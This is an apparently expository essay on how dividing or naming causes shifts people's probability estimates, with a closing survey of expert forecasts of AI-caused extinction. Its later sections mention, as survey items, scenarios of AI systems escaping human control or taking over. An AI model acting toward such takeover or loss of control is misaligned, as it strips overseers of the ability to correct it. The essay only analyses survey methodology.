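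*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a later sampling model that covers cases where people judge the parts separately. The model moves low estimates toward the middle of the scale, so it predicts that the sum of the separate judgments will exceed the judgment of the whole by more when there are more parts. An example that lowers a single estimate can therefore still add to the total when people judge it separately.

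### Quantum models

Busemeyer and colleagues model judgment with the mathematics of quantum physics instead of ordinary probability theory. They don't claim that the brain relies on quantum physics. In their model, thinking about one question can change how a person answers the next.

The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and a possible answer as a direction. In the simplest case, the probability of the answer is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so an angle of 45 degrees gives a probability of 50 percent. Suppose the person first considers another question, whose "yes" direction is 20 degrees from the arrow. She can then reach the original answer through either "yes" or "no" to the new question. The probabilities of these two routes add up to about 75 percent if the new direction lies between the arrow and the original answer, and about 25 percent if it lies on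 the other side of the arrow.

In ordinary probability theory, the two routes would have to total 50 percent. The quantum model allows a gap in either direction, which physicists call interference. It can therefore describe both the usual rise from unpacking and the fall that occurs when the list names an unlikely example. But this flexibility makes the model less useful for predicting the effect of a new list, unless a researcher can work out the angles beforehand.

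### Vivid and far-fetched scenarios

Suppose a questionnaire asks for the probability that a city will lose power for a whole day next year. One version mentions a violent storm, and another mentions a meteorite, each followed by "or some other cause". The table shows what the accounts imply when people give one probability for the whole description.

| Account | Vivid, convincing scenario | Far-fetched scenario |
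| --- | --- | --- |
| Original support theory | Rise or no change | Rise or no change |
| Narrow reading of categories | No change if people would have thought of it anyway, otherwise a rise | Fall |
| Averaging of support | Rise if it is stronger than the usual examples | Fall |
| Loss of simplicity | Fall if people already had it in mind | Rise or fall, as a new idea also works as a reminder |
| Sampling | Rise | Fall |
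| Quantum model | Rise or fall, depending on the angles | Rise or fall, depending on the angles |

Most of the newer accounts predict that mentioning an atypical example, such as the meteorite, lowers the estimate. They disagree more about typical examples, such as the storm, and the experimental results are also more mixed. Sloman and colleagues found that typical examples had no effect, while Dasgupta and colleagues found that they raised estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky, who did most to establish the increase, predicted it three times but observed it only twice. One of those two results came from comparing "not a guilty verdict" with "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". Many people may not have thought of a hung jury until they read about it, unlike a familiar fact such as England and France being in Europe.

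The type of quantity people estimate may matter too. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) reports that unpacking raised estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel. People naturally add emissions, so this result fits the idea that they add when they think about amounts and average when they think about resemblance.

Differences in method may also explain some of the conflicting results on "natural causes" of death. Tversky and Koehler's students gave a higher total probability when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately than when they judged natural causes as a whole. In a 1999 study that Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, students gave a lower probability to "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "a natural cause". The later study used weaker examples, but it also asked for one number instead of several, so comparing the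 two studies can't show which difference reversed the effect.

Findings on implausible alternatives also conflict. Dasgupta and colleagues cite research in which an outcome seemed more likely when people also saw implausible alternatives, perhaps because it looked strong by comparison. But Eva and Brooks found that even implausible alternatives lowered students' ratings of a diagnosis. The students may have taken those alternatives more seriously than experts would have.

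A forecaster who gives a single probability for a power cut caused by "a meteorite, a solar storm, a runaway balloon or some other cause" may set it too low because the examples sound unlikely. If she instead assigns 1 percent to each of the three examples separately, they add 3 percentage points to the total, even if she finds none of them believable.

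## How large the distortion is when the true probability is small

The two formulas for partition dependence agreed closely in the example of the late friend, where the evidence suggested a probability of 30 percent, but they give very different answers when the evidence suggests 1 percent. The calculations below are illustrations, not experimental results. They use a λ of 0.8, which gives equal shares a weight of 20 percent and is well within the range that the earlier experiments imply.

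### One event under two formulas

| How the form divides the possibilities | Equal share for the event | Linear formula | Odds formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event on one line, its opposite on one | 50% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Event on four lines, its opposite on one | 80% | 16.8% | 3.2% |
| Event on one line, its opposite on nine | 10% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

In the first row, the linear formula adds 0.8 percentage points (80 percent of the evidence) to 10 points (20 percent of the equal share). The odds formula raises the evidence odds, 1 to 99, to the power of 0.8, which gives about 1 to 39. Changing the form changes the answer by a factor of six under the linear formula and two under the odds formula.

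Every answer in the table is above 1 percent because every equal share is above 1 percent. If a form had one line for the event and 99 for its opposite, the equal share would be 1 percent and both formulas would give 1 percent. With more than 99 lines for the opposite, both would give less.

Some real questions do suggest thousands of categories. In *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Fox considers a traveler worried about hijacking after September 11, 2001. If she thinks only that her plane will be hijacked or it won't, her equal share is one half. If she thinks of the more than 20,000 domestic flights that leave American airports each day, she may start from 1 in 20,000. That is the chance that her flight is the one hijacked, given that a hijacking happens that day, so the overall chance that her flight will be hijacked is lower. Fox suspects that people would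 pay more to halve the probability that "your flight will be destroyed by terrorists" than to halve the probability that the next flight destroyed will be theirs, but he doesn't report a test.

The linear formula never gives less than 10 percent on a two-line form, because it adds the same number of points for equal shares whatever the evidence. In the odds formula, the evidence multiplies the effect of counting lines, so strong enough evidence can bring the answer arbitrarily close to zero. The proportional error still grows as the event becomes rarer. If the evidence supports a probability of 1 in a million, the odds formula gives about 1 in 63,000 on a two-line form, which is 16 times too high.

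Some people's answers rule out a floor of 10 percent. At the forecasting congress in Istanbul, the geometric mean for a break in US–Soviet relations was 0.14 percent, so at least one participant must have answered 0.14 percent or less. On a question with two possibilities, the linear formula can produce such an answer only if the weight on equal shares is below 0.3 percent. As with the wording experiments, the formula could still describe a group's average. If one person in five answers 50 percent and the others answer 1 percent, the mean is 10.8 percent but the median is 1 percent.

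An experimenter could distinguish between the formulas by showing people a rapid series of colored balls, in which red comes up once in 10, 100 or 1,000 draws, and then asking for the probability of red. For some participants, the other balls would all be one color. For the rest, they would be nine different colors. Under the linear formula with λ at 0.8, the extra colors lower the answer by 8 percentage points however rare red is. Under the odds formula, they divide the odds by about 1.6. When red comes up once in 1,000 draws, the answer would fall from 10.1 to 2.1 percent under the linear formula and from 0.40 to 0.26 percent under the odds formula. The experimenter would need every individual answer, on a scale that allows numbers well below 1 percent.

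### Random error

People could also overestimate the probability of rare events without any pull toward equal shares. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that people follow probability theory but make random mistakes when recalling events. Someone judging an event's probability goes through the episodes she remembers, counts those in which it happened, and divides by the total. She has a small chance d of misreading each episode, so she may count an event that didn't happen or miss one that did.

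These mistakes don't cancel out when the event is rare. Suppose she remembers 1,000 episodes, 10 of which contain the event, and d is 2 percent. On average, she misses 0.2 of the 10 and wrongly counts 19.8 of the other 990. Her count comes to 29.6, so she judges the probability to be about 3.0 percent instead of 1 percent. In general, if p is the probability she would give without errors, her average judgment is:

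(1 − 2d)p + d

An event she has never encountered still gets an average probability of d, entirely from false counts.

If someone judges several parts of an event separately, each part adds its own false counts, so the estimates for n parts add up to (n − 1)d more, on average, than a single estimate of the whole event. When d is 2 percent, five parts with a combined probability of 1 percent get a total estimate of about 11.0 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the single question. But the estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100 percent, because overcounting the rare one lowers the estimate for the common one by the same amount.

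On a form with two lines, the expression for the average judgment under random error is the linear formula with λ = 1 − 2d, so an error rate of 2 percent has the same effect as a 4 percent weight on equal shares. The two accounts differ when the number of lines changes. Splitting the opposite of an event into nine categories lowers the floor under the linear formula, but under random error the floor stays at d.

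The table shows how the three models behave on a two-line form as the event becomes rarer.

| Probability on the evidence | Linear formula (λ = 0.8) | Odds formula (λ = 0.8) | Random error (d = 0.02) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.8% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.40% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.063% | 2.0% |
| 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.0016% | 2.0% |

Costello and Watts tested their account with the rule that the probability of A plus the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". If random errors distort all four judgments in the way they propose, the errors cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. In two experiments, the difference between the two sides was very close to zero, as probability theory requires, even though the separate answers showed the usual biases. Costello and Watts argue that people who relied on rules of thumb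 would have no reason to make errors that cancel almost completely.

That is good evidence for errors of this additive kind, but it doesn't show that they come from misreading memories. A pull toward one half on every question would cancel in the same way. The odds formula also gives a difference close to zero. For two independent events with probabilities of 50 and 20 percent, the difference is about 2 percentage points. With probabilities of this size, an experiment would need very precise averages to tell the formulas apart.

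A constant error rate also fits some of the results described earlier poorly. The physicians in Tel Aviv put a heart attack patient's chance of dying in hospital at 14 percent on average, so under this account their error rate was at most 14 percent. The average judgments for the four outcomes, which covered every possibility, should then have totaled at most 128 percent, but they totaled 164. About 13 physicians judged each outcome, so chance may explain some of the excess. The account also predicts that naming an event's parts won't change a single judgment of the whole event, and it can't explain why weak examples lower that judgment.

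### Where the laboratory evidence stops

Almost none of the experiments on unpacking concern events with a probability below 1 percent. In the studies described so far, most of the average answers were well above 5 percent. The Istanbul questions go below 1 percent, but they tested the conjunction fallacy. The estimates for smallpox and other rare causes of death concern much rarer events, but there is no packed estimate to compare them with.

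Estimating the effect at 1 percent from a result at a higher probability requires an assumption about what stays the same. Tversky and Koehler's students gave "natural causes" 58 percent as a single item and a total of 73 percent when it was split into three parts. That is a rise of 15 percentage points, or about a quarter, and it nearly doubles the odds. For an event judged at 1 percent, the same rise in percentage points would give 16 percent, the same proportional rise about 1.3 percent, and the same change in odds about 1.9 percent. The data fit all three assumptions equally well because they come from a single point near the middle of the scale.

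### Insurance against named and unnamed causes

Insurance provides some evidence about rarer events, although it shows what people would pay rather than how likely they think the events are. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked consumers about hypothetical policies. According to Fox, people said they would pay more for a policy covering hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for one covering hospitalization "for any reason". The second policy covers everything the first does, plus other cases such as a routine birth, so it should be worth at least as much. Johnson and colleagues argue, from examples in real insurance markets, that people make similar mistakes when they buy cover.

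People may pay more to avoid a harm without judging it more likely. Fox describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people found an electric shock about as unattractive as losing $20. Yet they would pay seven times as much to avoid a known 1 percent chance of the shock as to avoid the same known chance of losing the money. Words such as "disease" and "accident" may raise the price in the same way, by making the harm easier to picture. Hospital stays are also fairly common, so the policy question doesn't test probabilities below 1 percent.

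Terrorism is a better example of a rare risk that used to be part of a catch-all category. In *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2012) explain that early property policies covered only the causes they named. From the 1930s, American insurers moved to "all perils" policies, which covered every cause they didn't exclude. Terrorism wasn't excluded, so insurers covered it for almost nothing, even after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center caused $725 million in insured damage. After the 2001 attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism from their commercial policies, and firms that wanted cover had to buy it separately, often at very high prices.

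A careful insurer would have raised the price after the attacks even without an unpacking effect, because they showed that one event could cost insurers about $40 billion and damage many of their customers' buildings at once. So although this looks like a very large unpacking effect, some of it may be a response to new evidence. Insurers' behavior before 2001 is more revealing, because they ignored a danger they had already seen. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that buyers and sellers disregard any risk with a probability below some threshold. They contrast this with the standard economic model, in which an insurer adds at least something to the premium for a small chance of ruin.

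Such a threshold can reverse the usual effect of splitting an event. Suppose a buyer ignores any risk with a probability below 0.5 percent. She will consider insuring against a loss with a 1 percent chance of happening. If someone instead offers her separate cover for each of the loss's five equally likely causes, each policy covers a 0.2 percent risk, and she buys none. Naming the causes can make insurance more attractive by drawing attention to them, or less attractive because each one seems too unlikely to matter.

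### Specialists and scenarios

Specialists know more ways an unusual event could happen, so they have more scenarios to add up. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics how easily history might have gone differently. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that an outcome they could already explain had been a close call.

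In one exercise, experts judged how likely a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been at successive points in the crisis, and how likely any more violent ending had been. They also judged particular kinds of violent ending separately. The probabilities of peace and of any violent ending added up to only slightly more than 100 percent. When Tetlock and Lebow replaced the single figure for violence with the sum of the separate scenarios, the total was well above 100 percent.

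The higher sum isn't necessarily the worse estimate of how dangerous the crisis was, because people who know how a crisis ended tend to see that ending as more likely than it was, and imagining other endings in detail may correct for this. But the total shows that the experts' probabilities were inconsistent with one another. The exercise also doesn't test very small probabilities, because the experts considered violence a serious possibility for much of the crisis.

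Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament that did include questions about very small probabilities. Specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence, and neither group changed the other's views much.

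Superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that natural causes other than a disease would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 23,000, so any fixed floor must be tiny for people with this much practice. Their estimates could still be distorted. Under the odds formula with λ at 0.8, someone who answers 1 in 23,000 to a question with two possibilities has evidence that suggests about 1 in 290,000.

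### Percentages or odds

The largest shift in the evidence on catastrophes came from changing how people write their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also surveyed 912 American college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5 percent that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

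| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Ratio of the two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

None of the models above could produce a gap this large with the settings used here. A floor of 1 percent on the percentage scale doesn't explain it either, since the median answer was 5 percent and people could have gone lower. Many people may have had no number in mind and chosen one that seemed "small" on the scale they were given. Five percent sounds small to someone used to percentages for elections or rain, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 sounds large compared with the odds of being struck by lightning.

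The follow-up survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. An experimenter could test the two changes separately by giving some people the same examples as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning) and others the 1-in-X format with only common events as examples, such as a die landing on five.

The median for AI was two fifths of the median for extinction from any cause on the percentage scale, and half of it on the other scale. Medians don't have to preserve such ratios, but the similarity suggests that people had some idea of AI's share of the total risk, even though the huge shift between the scales shows they had almost no fixed idea of the total.

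Both sets of answers could be wrong. A chance of 1 in 15 million over nearly 80 years amounts to about one extinction in 1.2 billion years, if the risk stays constant. That is an extremely confident estimate from people who had just learned to think in these units. We also can't tell from the survey how far specialists or superforecasters would have moved. They have more practice with small numbers, and many of the specialists already had an estimate in mind, so the effect would probably be smaller. But an effect one thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

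Forecasting records don't yet help to choose between such answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk. Simple rules, such as assuming trends would continue, did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

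The usual scoring method makes this distortion harder to detect. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 1 percent, someone who says 3 percent does worse by an average of only 0.0004 points than someone who says 1 percent. That is the same penalty as for saying 52 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. A forecaster can therefore triple every small probability and still finish near the top of a tournament.

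### Rounding and the lowest available answer

Many people treat small probabilities as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties in which many participants bid nothing for cover, apparently because they thought a loss was too unlikely to worry about. In the tournament, between five and ten participants answered exactly zero on each of four questions about extinction, and most of them were superforecasters.

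In the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that people usually underweight or ignore very unlikely events but overweight them when asked to think about them. On this view, asking about an unlikely event raises its estimated probability, and people answering a questionnaire with a separate line for each way a disaster could happen are asked many times.

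Rounding can turn the same belief into very different totals. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 1 percent chance and five equally likely causes, so each cause has a probability of 0.2 percent, but she must answer in whole percentages. If she rounds to the nearest whole number, she writes 0 for each cause, for a total of 0. If she doesn't want to call anything impossible, she writes 1 for each, for a total of 5 percent. With ten causes, the same caution gives 10 percent. These distortions can occur even if she doesn't forget a cause, lean toward equal shares or misread her memory, and they disappear if the form accepts one decimal place.

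A minimum of this kind can look like the floor in the linear formula. If most people answer 1 percent for events whose probabilities range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000, they may be giving weight to equal shares or choosing the smallest number that doesn't mean "never".

A list of permitted answers can let people express very small probabilities, but it may also lead them to think that small probabilities are the normal answers. A survey of researchers about existential risk from AI gave its 75 respondents a list that began at 0.0001 percent. Fourteen of the options were below 10 percent, and only two were above 90. Someone with no firm view who picks from the middle of such a list will choose a lower number than she would from the middle of an even scale from 0 to 100.

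Zeros also make the answers harder to combine. If nine people say 1 percent and one says 0, the arithmetic mean is 0.9 percent and the median is 1 percent, but the geometric mean is 0 because it multiplies the answers together. Analysts who prefer the geometric mean for small probabilities often drop the zeros, which removes the most skeptical people from the average. They can instead replace each zero with a small number, but then the result depends on the number they choose. Replacing the zero with 0.1 percent gives a geometric mean of about 0.8 percent, while replacing it with one in a million gives about 0.4 percent.

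## Surveys that ask for AI catastrophe by cause or scenario

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are single numbers for a packed event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that "doom" covers several paths, from people using AI to make biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control. The numbers also refer to different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

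If the laboratory results carry over to surveys about AI catastrophe, naming specific causes or scenarios should change the probabilities respondents give. A few surveys have done this, but they were not designed to test unpacking or partition dependence, so their results give only indirect evidence about these effects.

### Two questions about extinction

The most suggestive result comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group invited about 4,271 people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied between June and August 2022. One subset judged the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another subset judged the probability of the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

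Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated both questions in an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. A third subset got the general question with a limit of 100 years. Nobody saw more than one of the three questions.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
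| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

AI could also cause a catastrophe while humans fully control it, for example if a government uses it to design a virus. Loss of control is therefore only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it should get the lower number, but it got the higher one in both years.

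AI Impacts suggested that the result could be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or could come from the representativeness heuristic. People using this heuristic judge how likely something is by how well it fits their picture of the case, as when they rate Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird but leaned toward noise, adding that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent.

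### How much of the gap is chance

Her second point matters because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 100 people each answer either 5 or 10 percent, and 48 of them say 10. The median is 5 percent. If four people switch from 5 to 10, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

The actual answers were about as close to the boundary. Depending on the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of the 2023 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The top figure must belong to the question about control, because a median of 5 percent means that fewer than half said 10 or more. If about ten of the 661 people who answered that question had said 5 percent instead of 10, its median would have fallen below 10. The doubling of the median is therefore a poor measure of the size of the effect.

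The means are more informative. In 2022, the mean for loss of control was 4.8 percentage points higher. Given the published standard deviations, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 times in 100, so Grace had good reason to be cautious. In 2023 the gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but with many more respondents, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 time in 100.

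Grace and colleagues gave the versions to random subsets of respondents, so the people who answered each version should have differed only by chance. The 2022 survey had already shown the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the 2023 gap is one fluke among many comparisons. The wording probably raised the average answer, by about a fifth in 2023, which is a much smaller effect than the medians suggest.

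The 100-year limit also makes the event narrower, and the mean fell by 1.8 points, as it should, although a drop of that size could be chance. Narrowing the event by cause seems to have had the opposite effect.

### What the narrower question may have changed

This looks more like a conjunction error than a strict unpacking effect, because the two questions describe different events. In the conjunction errors at the forecasting congress in Istanbul, adding a cause also narrowed the event but raised the estimate.

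The explanation may still be close to the one for unpacking. "Future AI advances" is vague, and respondents may not think through the ways those advances could be fatal. "Inability to control" names one. On this account, the mean of 16.2 percent for the general question was too low to be consistent with what similar respondents believe about loss of control.

Respondents may also have misunderstood the question in one of two ways. Someone who read quickly might have given the probability that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and paid less attention to whether this would cause extinction. The outcome also included "severe disempowerment", and someone who thinks that losing control of powerful AI systems already amounts to disempowerment would have little left to judge after deciding that control will fail. Neither reading makes the answers consistent, but respondents might not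 make the same mistake if the question were worded more clearly.

A third version of the question could test for unpacking directly by asking about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment "through loss of human control, deliberate misuse or in any other way". The event is the same as in the general question, so any difference between the answers would come from the description.

Even if the whole gap is a description effect, the averages here are between 14 and 21 percent, so, as with the laboratory results, we can infer little from it about events with a probability of 1 percent.

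### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the analysis included 1,580 researchers. Answers to the general question now had a mean of 18.3 percent and a median of 10 percent. Pooling three versions of the question gave a mean of 18.2 percent across 1,489 answers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives matching figures.

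These figures don't show whether loss of control again got a higher estimate than AI advances in general. The pooled mean is almost equal to the general one, but if the other two versions were again about control and about the next 100 years, a high mean for control could have offset a low mean for the next 100 years. The two nearly offset each other in 2023, when the pooled mean works out at 16.6 percent and the general one was 16.2 percent.

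The new results support Grace's point about rounding. Between 2023 and 2024, the mean for the general question rose by about an eighth and the median doubled. The question's wording didn't change, so the doubling can't be a description effect. It shows that a modest shift in opinion, or in who replied, can move the median from one popular answer to the next. It also removes the contrast between 5 and 10 percent, unless the median for loss of control has risen too.

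### Other questions on the same form

Another comparison in the AI Impacts surveys bears on the number of categories. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2023, respondents gave the worst category a mean probability of 9.0 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. One might expect the worst category to get the higher figure, because the five-line question was conditional on very powerful AI existing and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction.

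A pull toward equal shares would produce a gap in this direction. An equal share is 20 percent on a form with five lines, and 50 percent if people consider only whether extinction happens or not. The means differ by 7.2 points and the equal shares by 30, so the linear formula implies a weight of 24 percent on equal shares, close to what Enke and Graeber found with colored balls. But in 2022 the two means were 14 and 15.7 percent, which implies a weight of only 6 percent. That figure is very uncertain because only 149 people answered the direct question that year.

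Another, simpler explanation is that people who foresaw disempowerment without much suffering may have put it under "on balance bad", a separate category. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the worst category exactly zero, so an equal split across the categories can't have set a minimum for their answers. The two questions differ in too many ways for the gap to be good evidence of partition dependence.

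While cleaning its data, AI Impacts found that some respondents' answers seemed designed to add up to 100 percent on questions where this made no sense, and it excluded some of these answers. These respondents had apparently mistaken the blanks on the form for a partition.

The survey's questions about automation show how listing examples might lower an estimate. On average, the 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of doing so at every *occupation* only by 2116. According to Portfolio, the dates were 2042 and 2098 in the next survey. Before the 2023 respondents judged all occupations together, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the later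 date. Full automation can't happen until the hardest job is automated, so thinking of a hard one makes it seem further off. But the definitions and instructions also differed, and the researchers say they don't know what caused the gap.

### The forecasting tournament by cause

The AI Impacts surveys ask about AI alone. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described by Karger and colleagues, forecasters estimated the probability of extinction from several individual causes and from any cause. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were as follows.

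| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0043% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% |
| Sum of these medians | 0.47% |
| Any cause | 1% |

The parts sum to less than half of the whole, the reverse of explicit subadditivity. The AI specialists' median for extinction from AI was 3 percent, and the specialists' median for extinction from any cause was 6 percent.

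The five causes aren't a partition, because they leave out climate change and anything that nobody has thought of yet. A careful forecaster should therefore give the whole a higher number than the sum of these parts, so a higher number doesn't show that forecasters are superadditive about extinction. The causes may also overlap, which would push the sum up. For example, a virus designed with the help of AI could count under both AI and engineered pathogens.

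The median estimates for each cause also don't have to add up to the median total, even when each forecaster's own estimates are consistent. Suppose there are only two possible causes and three forecasters. The first gives 1 percent to AI and 0 to nuclear war, the second gives 0 to AI and 1 percent to nuclear war, and the third gives 0 to both. The median for each cause is 0, but the median total is 1 percent because two of the three forecasters put the total at 1 percent.

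The discrepancy can also go the other way. Suppose three forecasters give AI and nuclear war probabilities of 4 and 0 percent, 0 and 4 percent, and 3 and 3 percent. The median for each cause is 3 percent, so the medians sum to 6 percent. The forecasters' totals are 4, 4 and 6 percent, with a median of 4 percent. Someone who saw only the medians would think these forecasters had overrated the individual causes.

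Means do add up when everyone's answers are consistent, so they avoid this problem. But with probabilities this small, one person who answers 20 percent can outweigh dozens who answer less than a tenth of a percent. The superforecasters' estimates for AI differed by many orders of magnitude, so their mean would mostly reflect a few people's answers.

A better check would compare each forecaster's total for all causes with the sum of her answers for individual causes. If the sum exceeded the total, her answers would be inconsistent, provided she didn't count the same disaster twice. If it fell short, the difference would be what she left for unnamed causes. Nobody can calculate that difference from the group medians. A forecaster with a total of 1 percent, the superforecasters' median, and a sum of about 0.5 percent would have left half of the risk to unnamed causes, a surprisingly large share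 given how little people usually leave for "everything else".

### Dividing an assumed catastrophe

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* introduced the survey as different from earlier ones because its questions were about what the long-term risks are. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of those earlier surveys between 2012 and 2014, and its participants estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was.

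Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among six lines. Five of them named scenarios:

- A single, highly capable AI system takes over.
- Many AI systems that seek influence gradually gain control.
- People build AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, and the world drifts away from what they care about.
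- AI leads to a war.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The sixth line was for other scenarios. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

This design prevents one of the errors described in earlier sections. The answers have to total 100 percent, so naming more scenarios can't inflate the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. An analyst who wants the probability of a particular scenario can multiply its share by a separate estimate of that overall probability.

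The shares are still exposed to partition dependence. With six lines, an equal split gives each scenario about 17 percent, and the five named scenarios together get 83 percent. If the form had divided misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and other misuse, three of its eight lines would be for misuse, and an equal split would give misuse 37.5 percent. Suppose a respondent would assign misuse 10 percent based on her evidence alone, but puts a weight of 20 percent on equal shares. By the linear formula, misuse gets about 11 percent on the six-line form and 15.5 percent on the eight-line one.

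Funders deciding which danger deserves more work would care about that difference, but they couldn't detect it from this survey because everyone divided their answers among the same six lines. Roughly equal answers wouldn't show that respondents were relying on equal shares either, since specialists could have good reasons to think several scenarios are about equally likely.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey also asked about scenarios one at a time, but researchers rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved rather than its probability. Grace and colleagues point out that a rating of "substantial concern" could mean that a researcher thinks a scenario is likely, that it would be terrible, or both. The ratings can't be added up, so they can't be used to test whether the scenarios' probabilities sum to more than the probability researchers give to catastrophe overall.

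### The objection to the framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the questions in such surveys are biased. He was invited to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some ask respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk, which he doubts most respondents do.

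Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should find out. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't rebut the objection that asking it this way raises the estimates.

The complaint about assuming powerful AI applies to the survey's five-outcome question but not to its three direct questions about extinction. The five-outcome question names good and neutral futures as well as bad ones, so it doesn't direct attention only to disaster. Its median for the worst category was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, the same as for the general question about extinction. Its mean in 2023 was much lower than the general question's, so the framing may affect how many people give very high numbers, but it doesn't seem to have created the typical respondent's concern.

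Comparing the versions can't reveal a bias that they all share. Every version mentions human extinction, and asking about an unlikely event may be enough to make people overweight it. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. This suggests that researchers seldom mention extinction first when nobody brings it up. The result is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

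Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions involve speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would occur. The question about human control did name a mechanism, at least in outline, and its average was higher. Describing a mechanism in detail would make the question clearer but might also make the event seem more likely.

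### Comparisons that can and can't test the effect

Description effects are hard to isolate by comparing surveys, because surveys can also differ in their respondents, answer formats and dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of AI Impacts' general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", and people chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced for more than two years. Any of these differences could have raised the answers.

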